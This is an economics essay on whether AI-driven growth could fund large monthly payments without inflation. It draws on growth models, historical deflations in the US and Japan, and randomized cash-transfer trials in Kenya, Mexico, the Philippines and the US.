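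This example assumes the doubling. Growth models determine relative prices, such as how many software subscriptions a month's rent could buy. The general price level also depends on the money supply and how quickly money is spent, as in the equation of exchange. If the money supply grew slowly, rent could stay the same in dollars while everything else got cheaper.

### The assumption behind explosive growth

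Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also treat tasks as complements but find that growth can be much faster. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines can do steadily harder tasks over time. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines can eventually do them all. They simulate full automation within 20 years and within 5, and report growth about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case. With ordinary growth near 2 percent, that would mean roughly 20 percent a year, enough for the $1,000 payments. Wages collapse in both simulations. If tasks have no maximum difficulty and enough hard ones always remain, wages can rise forever, and output grows at about the pace of the past century.

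Full automation changes growth so much because production no longer needs human labor, the one input that nobody can manufacture. As long as some tasks need people, a shortage of workers limits how much extra machines can add to output. Once machines can do everything, including building more machines, output depends only on the stock of machines and how productive they are. Suppose an economy invests 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its machines to wear each year, and gets 40 cents of annual output from each dollar of machines. Its machine stock grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. If better technology doubles the output per dollar, the stock grows by 11 percent a year, and after another doubling, by 27 percent.

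Automated research could speed this up further, since new ideas improve the machines that produce the next ideas. Aghion and colleagues show that, mathematically, incomes could then become infinite within a finite time. But they note that this may not happen if good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, because AI would improve the search for ideas without changing which ideas there are to find.

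In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) get both outcomes from one model by changing the share of tasks that machines eventually do. Growth explodes if that share reaches 100 percent. If 5 percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Their examples of work likely to stay human for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

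They also calculate what happens when AI becomes infinitely productive at only part of the economy. If that part makes up a share s of GDP, total output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinite free software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is one-half. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, the formula gives a gain of about 19 percent with their preferred σ of 0.3. About 17 months of $1,000 payments would expand the money supply by the same percentage. The payments would continue after this one-time gain in output.

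The result depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.5, automating all cognitive work raises output by 50 percent, and if it is 0.75, output more than triples. At one or above, infinite productivity at any task would make total output infinite. The calculation also holds the amount of other work fixed. If displaced office workers took up nursing or construction, output would rise further, though retraining them would take time.

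Critics object to the fixed list of tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones underestimates how general-purpose AI will be, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti treat innovation as a new way of doing an old task. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a GPS-guided tractor. This approach works less well for a product that lets people skip a task altogether.

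Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation are also uncertain. They used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". They find that machines in US private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

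Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to these bottlenecks. The historical evidence favors the economists, since no earlier technologies produced lasting growth close to 13 percent in the United States. But none of them could do every human task, so we can't tell from history alone whether AI will produce such growth.

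### How fast output grows in recent simulations

When Jones and Tonetti project automation forward at its historical pace, growth speeds up only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. They also simulate an economy in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In an updated version that Jones presented in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13 percent around 2040.

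Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) brought together economists from both sides of the debate in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper for the Anthropic Institute, which is connected to the AI company Anthropic. Their three scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely businesses use it and how much it saves on each task. Annual GDP growth by 2030 is 2.4 percent in the modest scenario, 5.4 percent in the substantial one and 15.4 percent in the extreme one. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

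The table shows the monthly payment per adult that each growth rate could support without raising prices, under the same assumptions as the earlier $1,000 example.

| Simulation or forecast | Annual growth | Monthly payment with level prices |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, 2030 | 2.4% | $181 |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace, 2075 | 2.5% | $189 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, 2030 | 5.4% | $407 |
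| Jones, computer-industry pace, about 2040 | 13.0% | $980 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, 2030 | 15.4% | $1,161 |
| Bayesian Investor, 2040 | at least 30% | at least $2,263 |

The figures from Jones and from Jones and Tonetti are for income per person, so total output would grow slightly faster. Even so, only the fastest-growth cases come close to supporting payments of $1,000 a month, and none would support $4,000, which is nearer to what most Americans would call a high income.

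The extreme scenario might still understate the growth Musk expects, because Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, and he expects robots to do much of the physical work. They also omit some of the ways automated research could speed up further automation. The result also depends on how quickly companies can add machines, data centers and other capital. In the extreme scenario, AI raises 2030 GDP 32 percent above what it would otherwise have been. The gain falls to 21 percent if capital is harder to expand and rises to 43 percent if capital is available without limit at the usual return.

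Cost disease appears even in this boom. By 2030, wages in occupations that AI does not directly affect, such as electrical work, are 34 percent higher than they would be without AI, after adjusting for the general price level. Pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI. Legal advice would therefore become cheaper for households, while rewiring a kitchen would become more expensive. Capable robots could end the shortage of workers in jobs like electrical work, but not a shortage of land.

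Coey (2025) argues that AI can transform large parts of the economy and substantially raise living standards even while cost disease holds back total growth. That is a good reason not to treat GDP as a full measure of AI's benefits. But it does little to support Musk's argument about inflation, because the equation uses measured output. A free AI tutor might be worth thousands of dollars a year to a family while adding almost nothing to that output.

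### Penthouses, land and minerals

In April 2026, soon after Musk posted his proposal for federal checks, an X user asked who would get the penthouse suite if money meant nothing. Musk answered that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*. He recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels, science fiction about a society of great abundance, as the best picture of that future.

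Several orders of magnitude would mean at least a thousandfold increase in output. In the formula from Jones and Tonetti, with σ at one-half, productivity would have to become infinite in 99.9 percent of today's economy to raise output that much. With σ at 0.3, the remaining tasks could make up only about one ten-millionth of GDP. Moving workers into those tasks would relax these limits, but Musk's claim still requires bottlenecks to disappear almost completely.

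Robots could build more large apartments with good views, and taller towers with more homes on each plot. But part of a penthouse's appeal is being above the neighbors and close to a desirable part of town. If everyone had one, it would lose some of what buyers now pay for. Fox Business quoted a similar objection from the AI executive Pratyush Rai, that people with high-income checks would all be competing for "the same houses, land, schools".

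Equal checks would change that competition slightly, since an extra $1,000 a month means more to a poor household than to a rich one. Some families would outbid others who now live in the best districts. But the number of homes there would stay the same, so much of the added money would go to landlords and existing owners.

Robots can build houses, but they cannot make more land. If land accounts for half the price of a home and robots cut construction costs by 90 percent, the home becomes 45 percent cheaper as long as the price of land stays the same. If the price of land doubles, the home costs 5 percent more. Briefs' *Musk's "Universal High Income" Pitch Hits A 4 Million-Home Wall* (2026) cites estimates from Realtor.com economists that the United States is short of 4 million to 10 million homes. Cheaper construction could close much of that gap where builders have land and permission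 to use it. Elsewhere, local limits on building would keep homes scarce no matter how productive robots were.

Energy is less rigidly limited than land. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly. They cite Carnot's theorem, which caps the share of heat an engine can turn into useful work. This cap does not limit how many plants people can build. If robots made solar panels and power stations cheaply, energy could expand a great deal before fuel, sites or materials ran short. This expansion would take years of construction, and demand from AI could push up electricity prices in the meantime.

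When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model, growth can end in stagnation even after machines have taken over human work. Better mining, recycling and substitute materials would delay stagnation, possibly for a very long time. The result is therefore more relevant to whether growth can continue indefinitely than to prices over the next ten years.

People value some goods because they are scarce. Robots could copy a Vermeer down to the brushstrokes, but collectors would still compete for the original. People would also still compete for front-row seats at a final and places at the most selective schools. Korinek and Suh also consider what they call "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. A high universal income would give people more money to spend on all of these.

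Higher rents would count as inflation, but the equation of exchange leaves out sales of old paintings and existing houses. Musk could be right that consumer prices would fall, even if homes in good neighborhoods became unaffordable.

### Spending before the output arrives

Expectations of an AI boom could push up prices before the boom begins. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a widely discussed post, later expanded into a paper, that if people expected transformative AI soon, inflation-adjusted interest rates would already be high. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that people who expect to be much richer later want to save less and borrow more now, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them then. Interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

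A standard formula gives an idea of the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience adds 1 percentage point and γ is one, expected growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 15 percent implies 16 percent. If γ is two, expected growth of 15 percent implies 31 percent. Rates of 16 or 31 percent are far above those in the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, where the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent in the extreme case. They acknowledge that their model lacks this link between growth and returns, and that including it could raise the return substantially.

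Higher interest rates would keep the extra demand in check. If households spent 2 percent more because they expected to be richer, and output had not yet changed, prices would rise by 2 percent even with no new money. Companies would add to the pressure by competing for builders, chips and electricity to prepare for the boom. The Fed would have to raise its rate just to avoid stimulating the economy. If the real rate that balances saving and investment rose by three percentage points and the Fed did not respond, the effect would be much the same as a three-point cut in normal times.

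Treasury payments would make this harder to manage, particularly if people expected them to continue and grow. Musk has encouraged people to act on his forecast, telling podcast listeners that if his predictions come true, "saving for retirement will be irrelevant" (eWeek, *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*, 2026). If people take that advice, they will spend more before AI has produced the goods to meet their demand.

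Higher interest rates would also weaken Musk's claim that AI will solve the US debt problem. The Treasury regularly replaces maturing bonds with new ones, so if investors demanded higher rates because they expected a boom, its interest costs would start rising before the extra tax revenue came in.

People might respond to the same expectations by saving more. Maresca (2025) models households that race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, because owning more capital gives them a strategic advantage. Interest rates still rise well before any breakthrough, since people would rather own productive assets than lend their money. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, a post about the paper, notes that higher saving means lower consumption in the short term. That would ease the pressure on consumer prices, although much of the money could go into data centers and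 equipment and raise prices there instead.

How much people save also depends on the kind of growth they expect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects unlimited software but no cheaper housing has a good reason to keep saving for a house. Cost disease could therefore weaken the rush to spend and also make a general fall in prices less likely.

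Interest rates are only a rough test of what investors believe. In 2023, when Chow and his coauthors first made their argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Those rates are weak evidence of what investors expect now. High rates would not necessarily prove Musk right either, because people who feared that AI would kill them would also have little reason to save.

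## What falling prices have done in the past

Musk expects governments to end up fighting deflation. In his November 2025 interview with Nikhil Kamath, he said that interest rates might then "go to zero" and that the national debt would become a smaller problem, Fortune reported. Many economists would find falling prices and near-zero interest rates alarming because the two accompanied the Great Depression. Sending people new money is a well-known remedy for such a slump. But prices also fell for much of the late nineteenth century while the US economy grew quickly.

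### How deflation does harm

Deflation hurts borrowers because they owe a set number of dollars, and dollars become harder to earn. A household with an income of $7,500 a month and a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage at a fixed rate of 6 percent pays $1,799 a month, or 24 percent of its income. The table shows the household's position ten years later if prices and its pay both rise by 2 percent a year, and if both fall by 3 percent a year.

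| After ten years | 2% inflation | 3% deflation |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $9,142 | $5,531 |
| Mortgage payment as a share of income | 20% | 33% |
| Balance still owed | $251,000 | $251,000 |
| Balance in the dollars of the first year | $206,000 | $340,000 |

With deflation, the household owes more in real terms after 120 payments than it originally borrowed. If the home cost $350,000 and its price fell at the same rate as other prices, it would now be worth about $258,000, barely more than the balance. Refinancing at a lower rate would reduce the interest, but the borrower would still have to repay the principal in dollars of rising value, as Bernanke, then a Fed governor, pointed out in *Deflation* (2002). Lenders gain what borrowers lose, unless the borrowers default. The economist Irving Fisher described in 1933 how this process, which he called debt deflation, could feed on itself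 as struggling debtors cut their spending and prices fell further.

The Treasury is a borrower too, and interest on the national debt is on track to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to the Miami Herald. Zero interest rates would eventually save about that much each year, but if prices fell by 3 percent a year, the real value of a $38 trillion debt would rise by about $1.2 trillion annually.

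Falling prices also give people a reason to delay purchases. A buyer who expects a $40,000 car to cost 1 percent less next year saves $400 by waiting, which may not be worth a year without a car. At 10 percent, the saving is $4,000. Companies can put off new factories for the same reason. Falling prices can also lead to layoffs, because employers find it hard to cut wages. If a company's prices fall and its wages don't, each worker costs more relative to what the company's products sell for.

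In an ordinary recession, the Fed encourages spending by cutting interest rates. It can't cut them far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay to lend it. Bernanke gave the example of a one-year loan at zero interest while prices fall by 10 percent. The borrower repays dollars that buy about 10 percent more than the dollars he borrowed, so the loan is expensive even though it carries no interest. Americans faced roughly those conditions in the early 1930s. According to Bernanke, the Fed apparently made matters worse by taking near-zero rates as a sign that money was already easy to borrow.

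### Two reasons for prices to fall

Economists distinguish deflation caused by rising productivity from deflation caused by collapsing demand. *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, calls the first good and the second bad. They differ in what happens to total spending, which is M × V in the equation of exchange. If spending grows by 3 percent and output grows by 4 percent, prices fall by about 1 percent. If spending drops by 10 percent and output falls by 4 percent, prices fall by about 6 percent.

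Falling prices are easier on borrowers when productivity is rising than when demand is collapsing. If output per worker rises by 3 percent a year while prices fall by 3 percent, employers take in about the same number of dollars per worker and can keep pay level. The household in the example would still spend 24 percent of its income on the mortgage, and the rest of its pay would buy more each year. When demand collapses, employers take in fewer dollars, so they have to cut pay or jobs.

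Bernanke wrote in 2002 that deflation almost always comes from a collapse in demand. He knew of no clear case caused by rising productivity, although he thought China might be an example. Some economic historians believe the United States had productivity-driven deflation a century earlier.

### The United States, 1875 to 1900

Between 1875 and 1900, US prices fell by about 1 percent a year while real output grew by just over 4 percent a year, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Deflation and Economic Growth* (1998). Over 25 years, those rates would leave prices about 22 percent lower and the economy more than two and a half times as large. The figures are rough because nobody kept modern national accounts at the time. The gold standard, which tied the dollar to a fixed amount of gold, limited how fast the money supply could grow. Output grew faster than spending and prices slowly fell, which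 is close to what Musk predicts for AI.

*Good versus Bad Deflation* (Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish, 2004) used a statistical model to separate the causes of deflation in the United States, Britain and Germany. It found that growing supply and a shortage of money both pushed prices down, but that the shortage did little harm to output. It suggests that prices adjusted quickly at the time, which limited the damage to production, and it judged the deflation "primarily good". *Is Deflation depressing?* (Bordo and Redish, 2003), an earlier comparison of the United States and Canada, was more cautious because the two causes operated together, which a simple division into good and bad doesn't capture.

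Few people at the time thought the deflation was good. Farmers believed that crop prices were falling faster than the prices of the manufactured goods they bought, and many had large mortgages. William Jennings Bryan spoke for them in his "cross of gold" speech in the 1896 presidential campaign. According to the NBER summary, much of the hardship arose because people had not expected prices to fall. If they had, they could have borrowed less or on different terms. By the time Bryan spoke, a new method of extracting gold with cyanide was increasing the world's gold supply, and the deflation soon ended.

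### The Great Depression

Between 1929 and 1933, real output in the United States fell by almost a third and consumer prices by almost a quarter. Unemployment rose from 3 to 25 percent. Hourly pay in manufacturing fell by about a fifth, slightly less than prices, so employing workers became slightly more expensive in real terms as sales collapsed. These figures come from *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

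The United States suffered more than most countries. Across 15 economies, prices fell by a median of 18 percent, not much less than in the United States, but output fell by only about 7 percent. If falling prices alone had caused the damage, American output should have fallen by closer to 7 percent. Share prices and banks collapsed too, and economists still disagree about how much each contributed.

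The recovery from the Great Depression is the best historical evidence that a government can stop deflation by creating money. In 1933 and 1934, President Franklin Roosevelt cut the dollar's value in gold by 40 percent, which allowed the money supply to grow quickly. Consumer prices fell by 10.3 percent in 1932 and 5.1 percent in 1933, then rose by 3.4 percent in 1934, according to Bernanke. The government ended the deflation with interest rates already near zero and without sending checks to everyone.

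### Japan from the 1990s

Japan's long deflation was mild, with consumer prices falling by a total of just 4 percent between 1998 and 2012. Most of the trouble began before then, in the early 1990s, when share and land prices crashed after a lending boom and left banks with heavy losses.

Japan's real GDP per person grew by 6 percent between 1991 and 2000, compared with 26 percent in the United States. From 2000 to 2013, when Japan had most of its deflation, the gap was much smaller, at 10 percent and about 12 percent. Borio and colleagues adjust for Japan's aging population by measuring output per person of working age, which grew by more than 20 percent in those years, about twice as much as in the United States. On this evidence, the collapse in asset prices did more harm than the slow fall in consumer prices.

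Other economists blame deflation more. In 2002, Bernanke described a consensus that deflation had been an important part of Japan's slump. The economist Barry Eichengreen concluded in 2015 that, on balance, Japan's experience showed the dangers of falling prices, according to Central Banking's *Eichengreen says central banks lack will not ability to tackle deflation*. Japan could also have grown faster without deflation, even if its growth per worker looks respectable next to that of the United States, which had a severe financial crisis in 2008.

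### A comparison across 38 economies

Borio and colleagues gathered data on up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. They compared how fast real GDP per person grew in years when consumer prices rose and in years when they fell.

| Period | Average growth when prices fell | Average growth when prices rose |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1920–1938 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 1947–2013 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
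| All years studied | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The gap in the full sample comes mainly from the years between the world wars, especially the Great Depression. Borio and colleagues also compared growth in the five years before and after price peaks that led to lasting deflation. Growth fell by 3.6 percentage points after the interwar peaks. It fell by 0.6 points after peaks under the gold standard, but that drop could be due to chance. Growth rose slightly after the peaks since 1945, though the sample included only four.

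They also tested whether falls in house and share prices could explain the slowdowns. In the five years after a lasting fall in either began, total growth was about 10 percentage points lower than before. Once they accounted for these falls, they found no clear slowdown after peaks in consumer prices, even between the wars. They found no clear sign that high debt made consumer price deflation worse, but falls in house prices did more damage after unusually heavy borrowing.

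The sums help explain this result. In the 2008 crisis, Americans lost roughly $9.1 trillion on housing and $11.3 trillion on shares. By comparison, Borio and colleagues calculate that three years of 1 percent deflation would have raised the real value of US public and private debt by about $1.1 trillion, and lenders would have gained what borrowers lost. They caution that debt has since reached record levels and that modern examples of lasting deflation are scarce.

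The main criticism is about how they measured prices. Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2016), in *Deflation in Asia*, repeated much of the analysis with producer prices, which businesses receive for their goods. Historical records of producer prices are generally better than those of shop prices, and producer prices fall more often. Since 1947, the sample contains 29 lasting deflations in producer prices and only five in consumer prices. Average growth after the war was 2.1 percent in years when producer prices fell and 2.8 percent in years when they rose by less than 10 percent. Eichengreen and colleagues also note that failing to find a clear effect does not prove there is none.

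*Is Deflation Costly After All?* (Kaufmann 2020) argues that bad nineteenth-century data make deflation look harmless. Suppose the dollar value of output grows by 2 percent in a year when prices rise by 1 percent, so real growth is about 1 percent. If a faulty index shows prices falling by 2 percent, a historian will record a year of deflation with real growth of about 4 percent. Kaufmann avoided part of this problem by using US industrial production, which counts physical output, and by combining several price indexes to identify deflation years more reliably. His estimate of how much slower industry grew in deflation years rose from about 2 percentage points before these corrections to between 4.5 and 7.6 points after them.

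These criticisms make the late nineteenth century a less comforting precedent. But they do not show that falling prices caused the slower growth, because a weak economy also pushes prices down. The averages also do not separate deflation caused by rising productivity, the kind Musk predicts, from other deflation.

### Money from a helicopter

The best-known case for giving people newly created money is Milton Friedman's imaginary helicopter drop, from a 1969 essay. Prices rise in his story because people have more cash than they want to hold and try to spend it. But in the same essay, he argued that the ideal was a steady fall in prices, just fast enough to bring interest rates to zero.

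In 2002, Bernanke proposed a practical policy that he called "essentially equivalent" to Friedman's helicopter drop. The government would cut taxes broadly, and the Fed would buy enough bonds to keep interest rates from rising. He argued that this would work even if people saved the money, because they would buy shares or property, and higher asset prices would make it easier for others to borrow and invest. Direct payments would have much the same effect and would also reach people who pay little tax.

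In a speech in Tokyo in May 2003, he recommended a similar policy for Japan, in which the Bank of Japan would buy government bonds to fund tax cuts for households and businesses. He also suggested that the bank aim to return prices to the level they would have reached without deflation.

Bernanke had in mind an economy where spending is too weak to buy what it can already produce. Otherwise, the new money will just raise prices. Interest rates should also be at or near zero, since the central bank can cut them if they are higher. Even then, he preferred to begin by lowering the rates on longer-term government bonds. People must also expect to keep the money rather than lose it to later taxes. Bernanke cited research suggesting that they would believe a promise not to tax it back, because a government with large debts gains from some inflation.

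Critics worry about the central bank's independence. Governments usually keep politicians from controlling the money supply because creating money is a tempting way to pay for popular programs. In Tokyo, Bernanke answered that independence matters most when a central bank has to refuse a government that wants too much money, and that long deflation calls for more cooperation between the two. Such cooperation can be hard to end. The Fed held the interest rate on long-term Treasury bonds at or below 2.5 percent for nearly a decade, until a 1951 agreement with the Treasury freed it. The policy broke down because the money the Fed created to buy bonds was causing inflation.

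Officials would also have to judge how much money to send and when to stop. Bernanke acknowledged that they had little experience to guide them. A single payment ends by itself, and under Bernanke's later plan the Fed could leave an emergency account empty once prices recovered. Musk's checks, however, are supposed to replace wages, so stopping them if inflation returned would take away many people's main income. Congress would therefore find it much harder to end them than an ordinary stimulus program.

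Ball (2012) notes that after US interest rates reached zero in 2008, the Fed under Bernanke did less than he had once recommended. Ball attributes Bernanke's greater caution to an analysis that Fed staff presented in June 2003, and uses the psychology of group decisions to explain why it influenced him so strongly.

### Which case Musk's forecast resembles

Musk predicts that rising productivity will cause deflation, and the closest historical case is the United States between 1875 and 1900. The payments he proposes, like Friedman's helicopter money and Bernanke's tax cut, are a remedy for a different kind of deflation, caused by weak demand, as in the 1930s.

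Musk's forecast of zero interest rates also fits a slump better than a boom. Expectations of a boom raise real interest rates, as the growth models imply. Suppose the real rate that balances saving and investment rose to 6 percent while prices fell by 3 percent a year. The Fed's rate would then be about 3 percent, and the Fed could still cut it in the usual way before direct payments funded by new money were needed.

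Musk's argument works better if AI replaces wages faster than the owners of AI spend their profits. Many households could then run short of money, leaving demand weak even as output rose. A displaced worker with a mortgage would be in much the same position as an indebted worker in 1932, and Treasury payments would support his income and total spending. But Musk's forecast compares only money and output, and does not show that demand would fall short.

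Many economists expect AI to bring only disinflation. The Miami Herald cited Rick Rieder, an executive at the investment company BlackRock, who called AI a "force that pushes unit costs down and output up" but did not predict a fall in the overall price level. Musk warned of "massive disinflation" in April 2026 and of deflation in June.

If total spending grew by a steady 5.5 percent a year, the modest AI scenario from Korinek, Jones and colleagues, with economic growth of 2.4 percent, would leave inflation at about 3 percent, roughly where it was when Musk spoke to Kamath. Their substantial scenario, with growth of 5.4 percent, would bring inflation close to zero. Only their extreme scenario, with growth of 15.4 percent, would produce the deflation Musk describes. Unless the Fed allowed spending to grow faster, prices would then fall by almost 9 percent a year, far faster than in the late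 nineteenth century and close to the pace of the early 1930s.

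## What cash trials show about prices and work

The effect of Treasury payments on prices depends partly on how much of the money people spend and whether they keep working. Economists have measured both in randomized trials, which give money to people or villages chosen by lottery and compare them with others who get little or nothing. The main trials that tracked prices were in poor rural areas of Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines, and the most detailed trial on work was in the United States.

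### A large injection of cash in rural Kenya

Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya, in three installments over eight months. Each household's transfer equaled 75 percent of what such a household spent in a year. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) followed 653 villages. A lottery gave transfers to two-thirds of the villages in some clusters and one-third in others, so the researchers could compare heavily funded areas with lightly funded ones.

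In the busiest 12 months, the transfers equaled about 16 percent of the yearly output of the villages that received them, whereas $1,000 a month for every adult citizen would equal just under 10 percent of US GDP. Yet monthly price checks on 70 products showed an average rise of only 0.1 percent. The estimated effect was 0.4 percent in the month when each market area received the most money.

The money also reached people who had received no transfer. Eighteen months after the payments began, their households were spending 13 percent more than similar households elsewhere, mainly because they earned more in wages. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar sent to the area raised local output by about $2.50, a figure economists call the multiplier. Recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar within 27 months, and about 76 cents of it went to local producers. If those producers then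 spent the same share locally, and so on, the total would be

0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

which is somewhat above the measured figure.

Local businesses could sell more without raising prices because many had time to spare. The average shop or workshop had 1.9 customers an hour. A miller who waits all day for people to bring grain can serve twice as many without hiring anyone or buying a second mill. Land was a bottleneck, as growth models would predict. Its estimated price rose by 9 to 14 percent, although the increase could be due to chance.

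The $2.50 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about $1.40, so the true figure could be anywhere from roughly zero to $5. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, also co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board. The price result is much more precise, but a follow-up suggests it may be too low. Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024) modeled the same economy in *Slack and Economic Development*. In their model, the transfers raise prices by 1.3 percent and each dollar adds $1.50 to output. They expect transfers in cities to raise output less and prices more, because businesses there have less idle time.

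### Cash and food in Mexican villages

A Mexican food program provides a rare test of what happens when goods arrive along with purchasing power. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) compared 194 poor villages. The government had randomly assigned about half to receive monthly boxes of food, a quarter to receive cash and a quarter to receive nothing. The cash was 150 pesos (about $15) a month per household, and recipients valued the food at about the same amount. 89 percent of households qualified.

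The Mexican government gave some villages cash and others boxes of food. After 8 to 22 months, prices of the foods in the boxes were 0.2 percent higher in the cash villages than in villages without aid, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In the villages that received food, those prices were 3.7 percent lower than in villages without aid. Both kinds of aid made households richer, but the food deliveries also increased supply. This supports the logic of Musk's claim that prices can fall if output rises by enough. Timing also matters, since the government supplied the extra goods at the same time as it made households richer.

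The effect on prices varied between villages. In the less developed half, which tended to be poorer, smaller and more remote, cash transfers increased total village income by about 10 percent and raised overall food prices by 1.5 percent.

Limited competition explains part of this. Small villages in the program typically had between one and six food shops. Cunha and colleagues use a standard model in which the percentage change in price is

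Δd / (d + N × c)

where d is the strength of demand, Δd is the increase caused by the transfers, N is the number of shops and c is the cost of each item. If d is 10, c is 1 and the transfers raise d by 1, a single shop increases its price by 9 percent. With six shops the increase is 6 percent, and with 50 it is less than 2 percent.

### Higher food prices in the Philippines

The clearest evidence of harm from rising prices comes from a randomized evaluation of a Philippine cash program for poor households. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) found that the payments raised the prices of perishable foods in some markets. Stunting, meaning low height for a child's age, rose by 11 percentage points among children whose families did not receive the money. The effects were still present two and a half years after the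 program began.

An earlier version, *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Nonbeneficiary Children* (2018), reported that the program raised village income by 9 percent. Only perishable, protein-rich foods became more expensive, by 5 to 7 percent according to Egger and colleagues. Traders can truck in rice from another province when demand rises, but fresh food spoils on a long trip. Prices rose most where the program covered the largest share of households, because more neighbors were competing for the same local supply.

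| Trial | Money relative to the local economy | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 16% of annual output in the peak year | 0.1% higher on average |
| Mexico, all cash villages | 7% of village income | 0.2% higher for the foods in the boxes, possibly chance |
| Mexico, less developed cash villages | 10% of village income | 1.5% higher for all food |
| Philippines | 9% of village income | 5–7% higher for protein-rich foods, little change in others |

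The result depends on more than the size of the transfer. Kim and VanVuren (2026), in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, examine two reasons prices might stay low. Local businesses with idle capacity can meet new demand, but prices start to rise once that capacity is used up. A village that trades freely with its neighbors can also buy what it doesn't make, though this gets harder when the neighbors have received money too and want the same goods.

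Kim and VanVuren are preparing to test their model on a GiveDirectly trial in Malawi, with transfers of about $550 per adult. In most recipient villages, the transfers equal 100 to 150 percent of a year's local output. Kim and VanVuren predict that each dollar will raise output by $1.83. They also conclude that smaller payments to more villages would do more good than larger payments to a few, because large payments eventually use up idle capacity. The final survey results are still to come.

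Every American household would receive Treasury payments at the same time, so no district could draw extra supplies from neighboring areas that had received no payments. The country could import more goods, but not housing or most medical care. Musk is in effect predicting that AI and robots will create idle capacity across the economy. If they did, the Kenyan result would become more relevant to the United States.

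### The OpenResearch trial in Illinois and Texas

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the most detailed American trial. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low or moderate incomes. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year before the trial, so $1,000 a month raised it by about 40 percent.

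According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, through the nonprofit OpenResearch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who like Musk sells AI, had often said that the technology might make some form of basic income necessary. Separate research grants, including some from US government agencies, paid for the study's design and analysis. Pathways to Work, a federal clearinghouse for employment research, rates the design "High".

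The September 2025 revision of the paper reports that recipients worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and that their labor market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their annual income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 lower, or about $2,000 in another version of the paper by Vivalt and colleagues. Partners cut their hours by a similar amount. A household's other income fell by about 29 cents for every dollar it received. These effects grew over the three years.

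The researchers found no improvement in job quality, although supporters of basic income often hope that people will use the money to find better work. The researchers could also rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but no more likely to have started one. Younger recipients may have pursued more education. Recipients spent most of the time they gained by working less on leisure. Their spells without a job lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but not in the second or third.

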